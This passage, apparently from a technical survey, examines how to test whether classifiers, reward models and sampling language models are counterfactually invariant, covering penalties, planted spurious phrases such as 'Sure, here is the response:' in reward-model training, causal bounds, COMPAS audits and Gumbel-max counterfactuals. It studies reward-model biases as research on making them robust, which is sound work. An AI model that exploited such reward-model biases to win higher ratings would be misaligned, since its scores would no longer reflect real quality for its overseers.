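The researchers selected real reviews so that all the positive ones involved one concept, such as price. They then checked whether the trained language model was biased towards predicting "positive" when the concept appeared. With the within-label penalty, accuracy on Yelp reviews that mentioned price rose from 71% to 99%. On film reviews that mentioned music, it fell from 74% to 56%, not far above guessing. Measured bias for music was low, but this is weak evidence of success because a model that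 guesses also has little bias. The overall penalty raised accuracy on the film reviews that mentioned music to 88% but removed less of the bias.

The test for length used only observed responses. Reward models ranked 50 responses to each prompt, and the models trained with a stronger penalty ranked shorter responses higher. But short and long responses also differ in content, so this result does not show how the rating of a given response would change with its length.

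The discrimination test did change an attribute while keeping the rest of the text fixed. It filled in 70 templates with different ages, races and genders. Each template described a decision, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. The figures in the table are averages, and not every component improved. When a name implied the person's gender, the within-label penalty increased the gender effect from 0.181 to 0.264. Each component is also an average effect, so decisions that change in opposite directions can cancel out.

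Apart from the length rankings, these results all describe the language model trained on the reward model's ratings. Wang and colleagues define invariance as a property of the reward model, but none of these tests compares the reward model's rating of a response with its rating of the counterfactual version.

### Other groups test the same penalty

The penalty helped less when other researchers tried it. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on BERT's representations of the texts. They planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the training data, then varied how often it accompanied correct answers in the test data. In the worst case, the model chose the better response 54% of the time with the penalty and 47% without it, compared with 49% for random ratings. In shoe reviews where colour went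 with positive sentiment and size with negative, the worst-case figures were 34% with the penalty and 31% without. Both were well below the 49% for random ratings, so the model was still relying on the wrong feature.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained a better result with a much larger model. They planted "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses, then added it to test responses with 30% probability. An ordinary reward model picked the preferred response 59.2% of the time, down from 70.6% without the planted phrase. The MMD penalty raised this to 67.1%, recovering about 70% of the lost accuracy.

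Their own method reached 70.6% without a record of the attribute. It divides the model's internal representation of a response into two parts and calculates the rating from only one of them. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training alters the representation to make this predictor fail. The aim is to keep features such as length in the part that isn't used for the rating.

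Yang and colleagues also grouped real solutions to maths problems by length and compared the groups' average ratings. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 with their method and 0.09 with the MMD penalty, which is evidence that ratings were less strongly associated with length under their method. But because each group contained different solutions, the comparison could not show whether lengthening a particular solution would change its rating.

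### Editing one response at a time

A reward model that gives every response the same rating would pass any test of invariance, so it also matters whether a model responds to changes that should affect its rating. Yang and colleagues tested this by changing only the final answer in solutions to maths problems, so that, as in *UNMASK*, the edit itself defines the change. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, their model lowered its rating in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model. When they corrected a wrong answer, their model raised its rating in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the ordinary model.

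*DynaCF* (2026) applies the same approach to features that should not matter. It rewrites the chosen response to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone, and leaves the rejected response unchanged. It records how much the gap between the two ratings changes, and whether the rewritten response now scores below the rejected one. This measures effects on individual pairs, which dataset averages can hide. But a pair with no valid rewrite gets a sensitivity score of zero, the same as a perfectly stable pair. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests for length bias by comparing the ratings of two rewrites that have the same content but different lengths.

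Training on edited responses can also replace the penalty. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used a language model to improve or worsen specific qualities of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and trained a reward model to prefer the better version. They also paired answers with an unrelated question and trained the reward model to treat those answers as equally bad. They tested the reward model on 23 kinds of change that preserve a response's meaning, including paraphrases and irrelevant additions. It ranked responses more accurately than the comparison models for 21 of them. The experiment did not include Wang and colleagues' penalty, so it doesn't show which approach works better.

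### Why did the penalties often help?

Veitch and colleagues noted that the penalty was not guaranteed to make their models less sensitive to edits. Researchers have directly tested only one of several possible explanations for its success.

The benefit of a penalty depends at least partly on enforcing the right independence. Veitch and colleagues' experiments tested an alternative explanation, that any penalty might help simply by weakening the model. If so, the choice of penalty should not matter much, but the matching penalty did better than the mismatched one, which even made the clothing model more sensitive.

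Another explanation is that planted attributes are unusually easy to ignore. In the suffix experiment, the text consists of a suffix and everything else, and the coin flip does not affect everything else. Under these conditions, the most accurate model that passes the within-label test must be invariant:

1. If a model passes exactly, then among reviews with the same label, its outputs have the same distribution for both suffixes. Its average error is therefore the same for both.
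2. Its total error is therefore what it would be if every review had the first suffix and nothing else changed.
3. The model minimises that error by ignoring the suffix and giving the probability of a good rating based on the rest of the review.
4. The same reasoning applies to the second suffix. The best model therefore gives the same output for both versions of a review.

Less accurate models could pass the independence tests while responding to the suffix, but training favours accuracy. The remaining 1.4% of changed labels could come from imperfect training or from a penalty that did not fully remove the difference.

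This argument fails if the attribute changes something that also carries information about the label. Suppose that in both genres, 90% of reviews of good films and 10% of reviews of bad films are warm, but some critics are warm only about comedies and others only about romances. Warmth may then be the best evidence of the rating. A model that relies on warmth passes the test and so isn't penalized for it, even though changing the genre could change up to 20% of its predictions.

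A different planted attribute would test this explanation. For each review, an experimenter could draw one suffix for Z = 0 and another, independently, for Z = 1. Each would be "xxxxx" with probability 80% if the rating was good and 20% if it was bad. The published dataset would include only the suffix for the review's actual value of Z. Among reviews with the same rating, the suffix would be independent of Z, so the penalty would not discourage the model from using it. Yet changing Z would change the suffix in 32% of reviews. None of the experiments described here used such an attribute.

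The way networks learn may also help. A network could pass the test by letting a suffix raise its predictions for shoes and lower them equally for jewellery, but this may be harder to learn than ignoring the suffix. These experiments did not test whether networks learn such patterns. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues. When they removed parts of their method, the variation in ratings with length rose from 0.03 to 0.13 or 0.14. This confirms that the training method affects what a network learns, but not that networks don't learn effects that cancel out. They also trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, but compared only accuracy and training time, so we don't know whether larger models learn more ways to pass without being invariant.

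The edits may also be too similar to what the penalty targets. Words such as "great" and "terrible" are closely related to star ratings, so a model trained to make its output independent of the rating will tend to ignore them, and the adjective test changes these same words. A harder test would use complete reviews rewritten by people, with changes in length and detail as well as vocabulary. Ng and colleagues' weaker results show that the benefit varies between settings, but they do not isolate the effect of the edits because the model and data also differed.

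Two of the later papers prove mathematical guarantees, but only under assumptions that exclude the difficult cases, where effects cancel. Ng and colleagues prove that, under their model of how texts arise, the part of a text unaffected by the attribute can be recovered from data. They assume that if an event depends on the affected part, its probability changes for some values of the attribute. The exclusive-or example violates this assumption, because half of the reviews are warm in either genre. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for data from several environments, such as different groups of users. They assume that any event that depends on the irrelevant features has a different probability in at least two of the environments.

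## What assumptions, bounds and edited texts can add

An auditor who wants to draw a conclusion about invariance from a passed test has to add something that the corpus does not contain, such as knowledge of the causal graph, a restriction on the equations, an experiment or a set of rewritten texts. Each can narrow the range of possible agreement rates, sometimes to a single value. The corpus can sometimes refute the premise behind such a conclusion, but it can seldom confirm it.

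### Using only what the attribute does not affect

The simplest approach needs only the causal graph. Kusner and colleagues pointed out that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Changing the attribute does not change those variables, so the prediction stays the same. This is true for every individual, whatever the equations, so the agreement rate is exactly 1.

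A model of film reviews could follow this rule by using only the critic's newspaper and ignoring the review's text. If genre can affect all of the text, Fawkes and Evans's Proposition 4.6 rules out almost all models except constant ones. The rule is more useful when part of the text is clearly separate, like the customer's shoe size in the earlier example. A model that predicts returns from the size alone would be invariant to sentiment if sentiment never affects the size customers report. As before, the corpus could refute this premise but not confirm it.

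### A restriction on the equations

Quinzan and colleagues add a premise about the form of the equations. Their Theorem 3.2 concludes that f is distributionally invariant given W, in their sense of the term, if four conditions hold:

- S is a valid adjustment set for the joint effect of Z and W on the prediction.
- Apart from the attribute, each variable in W depends only on Z, on other variables in W and on its own noise.
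- Each of these equations is injective in the noise, which means that two different noise values never give the same result when the other inputs are fixed.
- The prediction is independent of Z and W taken together, given S.

Injectivity makes it possible to infer the noise exactly. Suppose the length of a review is 300 words, plus 100 if the film is a comedy, plus a number U for the critic's wordiness. A 450-word comedy review then reveals that U is 50, so the same critic would have written 350 words about a romance. The proof builds on this:

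1. The observed values of Z and W determine the noise, and therefore the value w′ that W would have had if the attribute had been z′.
2. For these cases, changing the attribute to z′ has the same effect on the prediction as setting Z to z′ and W to w′ from outside.
3. Since S is a valid adjustment set, the distribution of the prediction after that intervention is an average of P(f(X) = y | Z = z′, W = w′, S = s) over the values of S in the group.
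4. By the fourth condition, this probability depends only on s. The average is therefore the same for every z′.

Injectivity is hard to believe for short texts. Many satisfied customers write only "Great shoes!" If the equation for the text were injective, these customers would all have the same noise, and so would all have written the same complaint had they been disappointed.

In an earlier version of the paper, Quinzan and colleagues call the assumption untestable. That is true for a continuous variable such as a score, because some injective equation will fit any data. But if there is no confounding, a corpus can refute injectivity for a variable with two values, such as whether a review is long. Under injectivity, the noise could have only two states, so the shares of long reviews in the two genres would have to be equal or add up to 100%. Shares of 70% and 30% would be consistent with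 injectivity, but shares of 60% and 30% would refute it.

### What the required independence leaves

The fourth condition is much stronger than the independences that an auditor usually tests. If W and S contain all of the predictor's inputs, then W determines the prediction among cases with the same value of S. But the condition requires that, among those cases, knowing W doesn't change the probability of any prediction. Each probability must therefore be 0 or 1, which makes the predictor a function of S alone.

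If W contains the review and S is the newspaper, a model that passes must give every review in a newspaper the same label. If S is empty, the model must be constant. In the paper's main experiments, S contains only variables that the attribute does not affect, so a model that passes exactly must follow Kusner and colleagues' rule, and this conclusion no longer requires injectivity.

This also explains why the theorem does not contradict Fawkes and Evans, who proved that no set of independences bounds the agreement rate of a non-constant model. If W leaves out the text, the theorem guarantees only that group shares stay equal, which can happen even if every prediction flips. The theorem guarantees counterfactual invariance if W includes the text, but only for models that ignore everything except S. The exclusive-or example does not wrongly pass either version. When W records the critic's taste,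 the prediction is independent of genre and of taste separately, but the two together determine it, so the example correctly fails the fourth condition.

Quinzan and colleagues train predictors with a penalty on conditional dependence, weighted by γ. They measure dependence with a kernel method related to the MMD that also handles continuous variables. Reducing the dependence to zero usually makes the predictor too inaccurate to use, so they suggest deciding how much accuracy to give up, then choosing the largest γ within that limit.

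They measure success by simulating each case with many values of the attribute, calculating the variance of the predictions, and averaging it over cases. This variance is zero for an invariant predictor. The table gives results for two simulated datasets, in thousandths.

| Predictor | Error, dataset 1 | Variance, dataset 1 | Error, dataset 2 | Variance, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, γ = 0.001 | 0.012 | 54.9 | 0.0006 | 56.0 |
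| Penalty, γ = 0.5 | 0.685 | 51.6 | 1.56 | 11 |
| Penalty, γ = 1 | 3.47 | 48.7 | 2.77 | 1.4 |
| Only variables the attribute does not affect | 10.3 | 0 | 4.59 | 0 |
| Residuals, assuming additive noise | 2.73 | 59.5 | 3.97 | 26.2 |

In dataset 2, the penalty removed almost all of the variance, and the predictor was still more accurate than the one restricted to unaffected variables. In dataset 1, the penalty removed only about a tenth of the variance, and the error rose almost 300-fold. The last row shows the effect of a wrong assumption about the equations. The method subtracts the attribute's average effect, but in these datasets the attribute also changes how widely a variable spreads around its average, which subtraction cannot remove.

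The researchers also predicted income from US census data, with gender and age as the attributes. Nobody knows the true counterfactuals for real people, so they estimated one possible causal model and measured invariance against it. Here S was race and nationality, so a predictor that satisfied the fourth condition exactly would have to use only those two variables. As the variance approached zero, accuracy fell to about that of a predictor limited to unaffected variables.

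### Assuming how the cases pair up

Stronger restrictions on the equations can settle every counterfactual question. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) studies assumptions under which all models that fit the data give the same counterfactual answers. One family of models requires, roughly, that increasing a variable's own noise always moves that variable in the same direction. A critic whose comedy review is warmer than 70% of comedy reviews would then have written a romance review warmer than 70% of romance reviews. With independent noise and a known causal order, this is enough to determine the agreement rate.

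But the corpus cannot show that critics keep their rank. In the earlier example, one warmth equation kept every critic's rank and the other reversed it, yet both fitted the data equally well. Texts also have no natural ranking, so the auditor would first have to reduce each one to a score.

*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) describes a way to choose the pairing directly, without the equations. It treats changing an attribute as a plan for moving one group's distribution onto another's. A common choice is the plan that moves cases the shortest total distance. For reviews, this would pair each comedy review with a similar romance review. The method also uses the actual romance reviews in place of the ones the comedy critics would have written, which is safe only if there is no confounding.

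This pairing tends to favour the model under audit. Classifiers usually give similar texts the same label, so pairing similar texts raises the agreement rate. If the auditor measured distance by the label alone, equal rates would always produce an agreement rate of 100%, even in the exclusive-or example. The result usefully describes the two groups of texts, but it is evidence about individual authors only if there is a separate reason to trust the pairing.

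### Bounds instead of a single answer

An auditor who doesn't want to assume a pairing can calculate the range of answers that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues show how to do this for any known graph whose observed variables are discrete. Without losing generality, they replace each hidden variable with one that has finitely many states. They then search for the smallest and largest values of the counterfactual quantity among all models that reproduce the data. These bounds are as narrow as the data and graph allow.

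Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, turn this idea into a procedure for fairness audits:

1. Use a causal discovery algorithm to find the graphs that are consistent with the independences in the data.
2. Discard graphs that contradict background knowledge, such as any in which a criminal record affects a person's age.
3. For each remaining graph, give the hidden variables enough states to represent both the data and the fairness measure. With four binary variables linked by hidden causes, this takes 2⁴ + 1 = 17 states.
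4. Assign a hidden state to each person at random, in proportion to how well it explains their data. Update the equations and the probabilities of the states to match, and repeat.
5. Discard the early rounds. In each later round, calculate the fairness measure from the current equations and probabilities.
6. Sort these values and report the range that contains the middle 95%.

In a simulation with 50,000 cases, the intervals contained the true values of all three measured effects. The researchers then applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They counted a score above 5 out of 10 as high, and divided differences between groups into a direct effect of the attribute on the score, an indirect effect through the charge and the number of prior offences, and a spurious effect from common causes. The table gives their 95%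 intervals in percentage points.

| Attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (African-American or other) | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Age (over 30 or under 30) | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Sex (male or female) | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The direct effect is for a change in age in the opposite direction from the other columns. If COMPAS had treated defendants over 30 as if they were under 30, with the same charges and records, the share with high scores would have risen by between 3.3 and 45.1 percentage points, a wide interval that excludes zero.

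The narrow result for race is less informative than it looks, because the chosen graph has no directed path from race to the score. The zeros follow from the graph, and COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race by assumption. The spurious effect must then equal the observed difference, so its interval reflects little more than sampling error. Elsewhere in the paper, Rho and colleagues give the example of a judge whose racial bias affects a defendant's criminal record. If the graph included an arrow for that bias, it would no longer guarantee fairness. They also argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair, because an algorithm may be able to infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against African-American defendants.

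The intervals also differ from worst-case bounds because they depend on how the method spreads probability over the models that fit the data. For the film critics with q = 0.9, the agreement rate could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If an auditor spread probability evenly over that range, the middle 95% would run from 80.5% to 99.5%. This interval would exclude perfect invariance (100%) no matter how many reviews the auditor collected, even though the reviews are consistent with it. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

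Text has too many possible values for this method. A passage of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 10⁸⁹ possible values, and the number of hidden states grows with the number of values. Exact bounds can take exponentially long to compute even for small problems. The sampling method had trouble with only a few binary variables, and failed to converge for one of the measures involving age.

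An auditor could reduce each text to a few features, but the bounds would then describe only the process that generates those features. Reducing the text to f's label makes the calculation easy, but without confounding and with equal rates, it gives only the range from |1 − 2q| to 1.

### Learning the part of a text that does not change

Another approach tries to learn a representation of the text that leaves out everything the attribute affects. Ng and colleagues claim that a reward model trained on such a representation is counterfactually invariant. Their first theorem makes these assumptions:

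- A reversible function turns a set of hidden variables into the text, so the text loses none of their information.
- Some hidden variables are independent of the recorded attribute, and the rest depend on it.
- Any event that involves the dependent variables changes in probability for at least two values of the attribute.
- The learned model has the same structure and reproduces the distribution of the data exactly.

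By the theorem, the learned representation then contains exactly the information in the variables that are independent of the attribute. But changing the attribute can still change a variable that is independent of it. In the exclusive-or example, the warmth of a review is independent of genre, so the representation would keep it, although changing the genre reverses it. The claim of invariance therefore also requires the premise that the attribute affects none of the independent variables. The paper's diagram includes this premise, but no corpus can confirm it.

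The definition can also require removing too much. In the flattery experiment, evidence that an answer was correct was associated with the planted phrase, so on a strict reading the method should have removed that evidence too.

Even so, the method worked better than the MMD penalty in their tests. Its worst-case accuracy was 63% on the flattery data and 60% on the shoe reviews, compared with 54% and 34% for the penalty. On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on the part that the method was supposed to discard reached 53%. These tests measure robustness, not the agreement rate.

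A second theorem applies even when the attribute is not recorded. It uses ratings from several people and assumes that each person's rating is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, plus noise. Every rater must use all of the legitimate variables, and no irrelevant variable can influence every rater. Under these and some technical conditions, the variables that all the raters use are the legitimate ones. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the method could not distinguish an irrelevant feature that influenced every rater from a legitimate one. If all the raters preferred longer answers, for instance, the method would count length as part of quality.

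### Assigning the attribute to writers

An experimenter could recruit writers and send each one either a good pair of shoes or a defective pair, chosen by coin toss. As with assigning films by coin toss, a difference in the share of positive labels between the two groups would refute invariance, but equal shares would establish only interventional invariance.

Raghavan and Bareinboim give a general account of what such experiments can measure. They call a counterfactual distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions can produce samples from it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that the samples must also reproduce the dependence between different counterfactuals for the same unit. Here the unit is a writer on a particular occasion, and the agreement rate varies with that dependence. Measuring the rate directly would require running the same writing process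 twice, which Raghavan and Bareinboim's assumptions rule out.

Asking each writer for two reviews can still help if the auditor adds an assumption. Suppose some writers review a comedy and then a romance, while others review two romances, with chance deciding who does which. Assume that the first review has no influence on the second. Then

share of first labels that genre would change ≤ changes from comedy to romance + changes from romance to romance

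The second term on the right measures how much a writer's label varies between occasions for reasons other than genre. If f changes its label for 2% of the comedy–romance pairs and 1% of the romance–romance pairs, the agreement rate on the first occasion is at least 97%. If taste changed at random between occasions in the exclusive-or example, half of the labels would change in each set of pairs, and the bound would be useless.

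The assumption about influence is partly testable. If a larger share of writers' second reviews get positive labels after a comedy than after a romance, the assumption is false. Equal shares would not prove it true, for the same reason as before, but here the auditor can make it more plausible by leaving a few weeks between the reviews.

### Editing what the model sees

The writer's process can run only once, but the auditor can run f as often as they like, which makes some counterfactual questions easy to test. Raghavan and Bareinboim give the example of an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage and that auditors suspect of penalising red cars. Colour might affect the ticket directly, or it might affect how other drivers behave and so how fast the car goes. The auditors can recolour the car in the footage, which changes the colour the system sees but not the car's actual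 speed.

An auditor can directly edit some inputs, such as job applications and text given to a language model. For example, the auditor can replace a woman's name on an application with a man's and run f on both versions. The auditor then sees both predictions for the same application and can calculate the agreement rate for this edit without a causal model of the applicant.

The result concerns the direct effect of the name. Gender may also have influenced the applicant's choice of degree or how they describe their achievements, and the edit doesn't change those. The result covers every direct signal of gender only if the unedited text contains no others that f could use, such as a reference to a women's football team.

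A follow-up, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026), studies what else researchers can identify or bound with data from such experiments. These data can help, but only someone who can intervene in the process can collect them, so a fixed corpus is no substitute.

### How much a rewrite can prove

If the attribute affects the whole text, the auditor needs a complete rewrite. Running f on a review and its rewrite shows whether f gives both texts the same output, but not whether the author would have written that rewrite if the attribute had been different.

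A rewrite is good enough for auditing f if f gives it the same label as the true counterfactual text, even if the wording differs. Let d be the share of reviews whose label changes when the auditor rewrites them, and let e be the share of rewrites whose label differs from that of the true counterfactual text. The share of reviews whose label would change under the true counterfactual then lies between |d − e| and d + e.

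Suppose 30 of 1,000 labels change when the texts are rewritten, and at most 20 rewrites get a different label from the one the true counterfactual text would get. Then between 10 and 50 labels would change with the true counterfactual texts, so the auditor could reject invariance despite the flawed rewrites. If no labels changed with the rewrites, up to 20 could still change with the true counterfactual texts.

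Nobody can observe e directly, but an experiment can show that it is large. Suppose critics are randomly assigned to genres, and f labels 50% of the romance reviews positive. If f labels 60% of the comedy reviews positive after a language model has rewritten them as romance reviews, at least 10% of the rewrites must have the wrong label. But equal percentages would not show that e is small, because the errors could cancel out.

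*Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) explains that the causal hierarchy theorem also applies to images, so an edit can look realistic but misrepresent what else would have changed.

In simulations by Quinzan and colleagues, training on imperfect counterfactual copies made predictions vary less with the attribute. They generated 50 copies of each case with different values of the attribute. One method left the variable that the attribute affects unchanged, and the other replaced it with a predicted value, so neither gave the true counterfactual value. The variance of the predictions across attribute values was 0.0090 for a predictor that ignored the attribute, 0.0031 with the first method and 0.0030 with the second. Their penalty reduced it to 0.00035, but with a much larger prediction error than either kind of copying. Predicting the affected variable hardly improved on leaving it unchanged,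 probably because a prediction based on group patterns leaves out whatever is particular to the case.

### Proving invariance over a set of pairs

An auditor can consider every pair of texts that might be a true counterfactual pair, rather than choose a single rewrite of each text. If this set contains all the true pairs, and f gives both texts in each pair the same label, then f is counterfactually invariant. The auditor does not need to know how common each pair is or estimate a causal model. They could check every pair in a small set, or try to prove that f gives matching labels across a larger one.

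Sometimes we can prove invariance from a model's design, without any data. Quinzan and colleagues mention convolutional networks, which are designed to handle shifted images in the same way. A text classifier could replace every name and gendered pronoun with a neutral symbol before making a prediction. Two texts that differ only in those words would then become identical, so they would always get the same label.

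The auditor cannot confirm from the corpus that the set contains every true pair, because this depends on what authors would have written and the corpus contains no true pairs. If gender also affects which hobbies applicants mention, a set that only replaces names and pronouns will miss true pairs. The auditor can enlarge the set to include changes in hobbies, and then in tone and length, which makes the premise more likely to hold but the requirement on f stricter.

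The requirement can become too strict because the pairs form chains. If f must label text A the same as text B, and B the same as C, it must also label A the same as C, even if no author would have written A in place of C. If the set contains every pair of texts that differ by one changed or added word, a chain of pairs connects any two reviews, so f would have to give every review the same label.

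A useful model can pass if the set of pairs is narrower. For shoe reviews, the auditor might include every pair that describes the fit in the same way, however much the rest differs. A model that uses only that description would pass and could still predict helpfulness. It would be invariant to sentiment if customers would describe the fit the same way whether they were pleased or disappointed. To find out whether that is plausible, the auditor would have to study how customers write, for example by asking the same people to describe shoes that fit equally well but differ in quality.

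## Models that generate text by sampling

So far, f has always given the same text the same prediction. Chatbots can usually give different answers to the same prompt, because a language model writes its answer by sampling one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model behaves almost like f only at a temperature of zero, where it always takes the most probable token.

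When a model generates text by sampling, the auditor faces a second unknown. Suppose a bank's language model reads a woman's loan application and answers "Yes". Whether it would have given the same answer if she had been a man still depends on the application she would have written, but it also depends on how the random draws behind the two answers are related.

### Equal probabilities, any agreement rate

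Suppose for now that the auditor has both versions of the application, and that the model answers "Yes" or "No" with probability 1/2 to each. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose the sampler works like this:

- For the first version, the answer is "Yes" if U is below 0.5.
- For the second version, the answer is "Yes" if U is between s and s + 0.5, where s is a fixed number from 0 to 0.5.

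Each version gets a "Yes" half the time, whatever s is. The answers differ if U is below s or between 0.5 and 0.5 + s, so the agreement rate is 1 − 2s. It is 100% if s is 0, 50% if s is 0.25, and 0% if s is 0.5.

More runs would not reveal s, because this is the same problem as the steady and switching critics, with random numbers in place of critics. The auditor might find s by reading the sampler's code, but a developer could then install a sampler with a different s without changing how often either version gets a "Yes".

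The agreement rate also depends on both unknowns together. Suppose the model approves 90% of detailed applications and 10% of brief ones, whoever wrote them, and half of the applications from each gender are detailed. The table shows the agreement rate under different assumptions.

| | Draws paired for most agreement | Independent draws | Draws paired for least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender never affects the level of detail | 100% | 82% | 80% |
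| Changing gender always changes the level of detail | 20% | 18% | 0% |

In all six cases, the bank receives the same applications and approves half of the women and half of the men.

### Reusing the random draws

Two groups proposed the same way to pair the draws: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They use the Gumbel-max method, which chooses

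the token v with the largest value of log p(v) + U(v)

where p(v) is the token's probability and U(v) is separate noise for each token, drawn from a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, each token wins with exactly its own probability, so the method does not change how often the model gives any answer. To find a counterfactual answer, the researchers change the prompt and keep the noise.

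Chatzi and colleagues reuse the original noise by storing the state of the random number generator at each token and replaying it. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text whose noise nobody recorded. They can infer from the text only that each chosen token had the highest score at its position, so they draw noise values consistent with that and use them to generate the counterfactual text.

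Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens, A and B. Their probabilities are 60% and 40% under the first prompt, and 70% and 30% under the second. Under the Gumbel-max method, every A stays an A. Out of 100 answers, 10 of the 40 Bs become As, so the agreement rate is 90%, the highest possible with these probabilities. More generally, the method has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that an answer can change from one token to another only if the second token's probability has risen by a larger factor, or fallen by a smaller one, than the first token's.

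Therefore, if each answer has the same probability under both prompts, the Gumbel-max method always produces the same answer to both. The agreement rate is 100% only because of the chosen pairing, just as the agreement rate for critics would be 100% if the auditor assumed the steady process.

Other samplers pair the draws differently. A common one lists the tokens in a fixed order, gives each an interval between 0 and 1 as long as its probability, and picks the token whose interval contains a random number. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60% for one prompt and 30%, 50% and 20% for another. If both prompts use the same random number, they get the same token 50% of the time. With the Gumbel-max method they get the same token about 58% of the time, and the maximum for any pairing is 60%. The network and its probabilities are the same in each case.

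Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other pairings are possible. They justify their choice mainly by precedent, since the method matches a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Precedent is a reasonable basis for a convention, but it is not evidence about how the draws behind a given chatbot's answers are related.

Reusing the random draws can still provide evidence against invariance. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve and kept the same draws. The next part of the story stayed the same, but the ending changed. Lyra loses everything, while Maeve gets back a lost love. If the name had made no difference to the model's probabilities, the same draws would have produced the same story, so even one changed word shows that the probabilities differ.

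In another experiment, the model generated census records for 114 fictional people. Median income was the same for men and women. The researchers then changed each person's sex, kept the same sampling noise and regenerated the rest of the record. For most men, income fell or stayed the same, and for most women it rose or stayed the same. Sampling with new noise would also reveal a consistent shift like this, because it changes the average income for each sex. The Gumbel-max assumption matters for the narrower claim that a particular fictional person would have earned less.

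### Pairing meanings instead of tokens

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that this method keeps the wrong thing fixed. In their example, a language model plays an adventure game by choosing numbered options. It meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion. The model's choice of "2" is evidence that the noise for that token was high, so the token-level method makes "2" more likely in the lion scene as well, even though option 2 there is to face the lion.

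Their alternative first sorts actions into categories such as "cautious" and "courageous", and then works as follows:

1. Use the category of the actual choice to infer the noise that affects categories.
2. Keep that noise and calculate how likely each category would be in the new scene.
3. Reweight the model's possible actions in the new scene to match those probabilities.

An expert or another language model can supply the categories. The method needs only samples from the model, possibly many, and not its internal probabilities.

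In one test, the researchers altered the internal activations of GPT2-XL so that biographies it would have written about men became biographies of women. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with the token-level method. When the model continued Reddit comments after the last word of the prompt was changed, the most likely emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and in 32% with the token-level method.

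These results show that the method works as intended, but not that its counterfactuals are more accurate. It uses the observed category to predict the counterfactual one, and the test counts how often the category stays the same. An auditor who used the method to find out whether changing a person's gender changes the profession the model gives them would be assuming part of the answer, because the method favours keeping the profession the same. It should not hide a difference in overall rates, because Pona and colleagues prove that its counterfactual answers, averaged over the noise, match the model's ordinary answers to the new prompt. But if the rates are equal, it will tend to suggest that individual professions stay the same too.

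### Treating the draws as pure chance

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we don't need to pair the draws, because a language model's probabilities describe real chance rather than our ignorance of hidden noise. On this view, we can find out what the model might have answered to another prompt by running it on that prompt.

The argument uses a causal model without noise terms, in which each variable has only a probability distribution given its direct causes. Beckers's rule for counterfactuals is that an observed outcome tells us what happened under the actual causes and nothing about what would have happened under different ones. In a language model, every token of the answer depends on the whole prompt. Changing the prompt therefore changes the causes of every token, and nothing carries over from the actual answer. If the actual prompt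 was x and the answer was a, then for any other prompt x′

P(answer would have been a′ if the prompt had been x′) = P(answer is a′ | prompt is x′)

The right side is also the probability we would find by observing the model's answers to x′, or by sending it x′ ourselves. Observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities therefore take the same form. This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because the theorem concerns models in which hidden noise determines every outcome, and Beckers uses a different kind of model.

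The result covers the prompt, the tokens of the answer and the answer as a whole, and the only change it considers is a change of prompt. It does not cover changes inside the network. It also treats the prompt as the starting point, with no causes of its own, and does not specify how likely each prompt is. In the chain

attribute → prompt → answer

it describes only the second arrow. If we know that a female applicant would have written x′ as a man, we can run the model on x′. But the theorem cannot tell us that x′ is what she would have written.

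We cannot solve this by treating people's writing as pure chance too. Under Beckers's rule, the application she actually wrote would then give us no information about the one she would have written as a man, although we can learn a lot from it about her income, her vocabulary and how much detail she likes to give. Beckers recommends the nondeterministic approach when probabilities reflect real chance, and Pearl's when they reflect ignorance of hidden causes, as much of our uncertainty about a writer does.

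Computers generate random numbers with deterministic programs, so one could object that a chatbot has hidden causes as well. Beckers replies that counting these programs as hidden causes would make counterfactuals depend on irrelevant details. For example, if the program uses the time of day to start its random numbers, what the model "would have answered" would depend on the time.

Beckers also shows how different the two approaches can be. Suppose a model picks each number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, whatever the prompt, and has just picked 1. Under counterfactual stability, it would certainly have picked 1 for any other prompt. If the draws are pure chance, the probability that it would have picked 1 for another prompt is 1 in 1,000.

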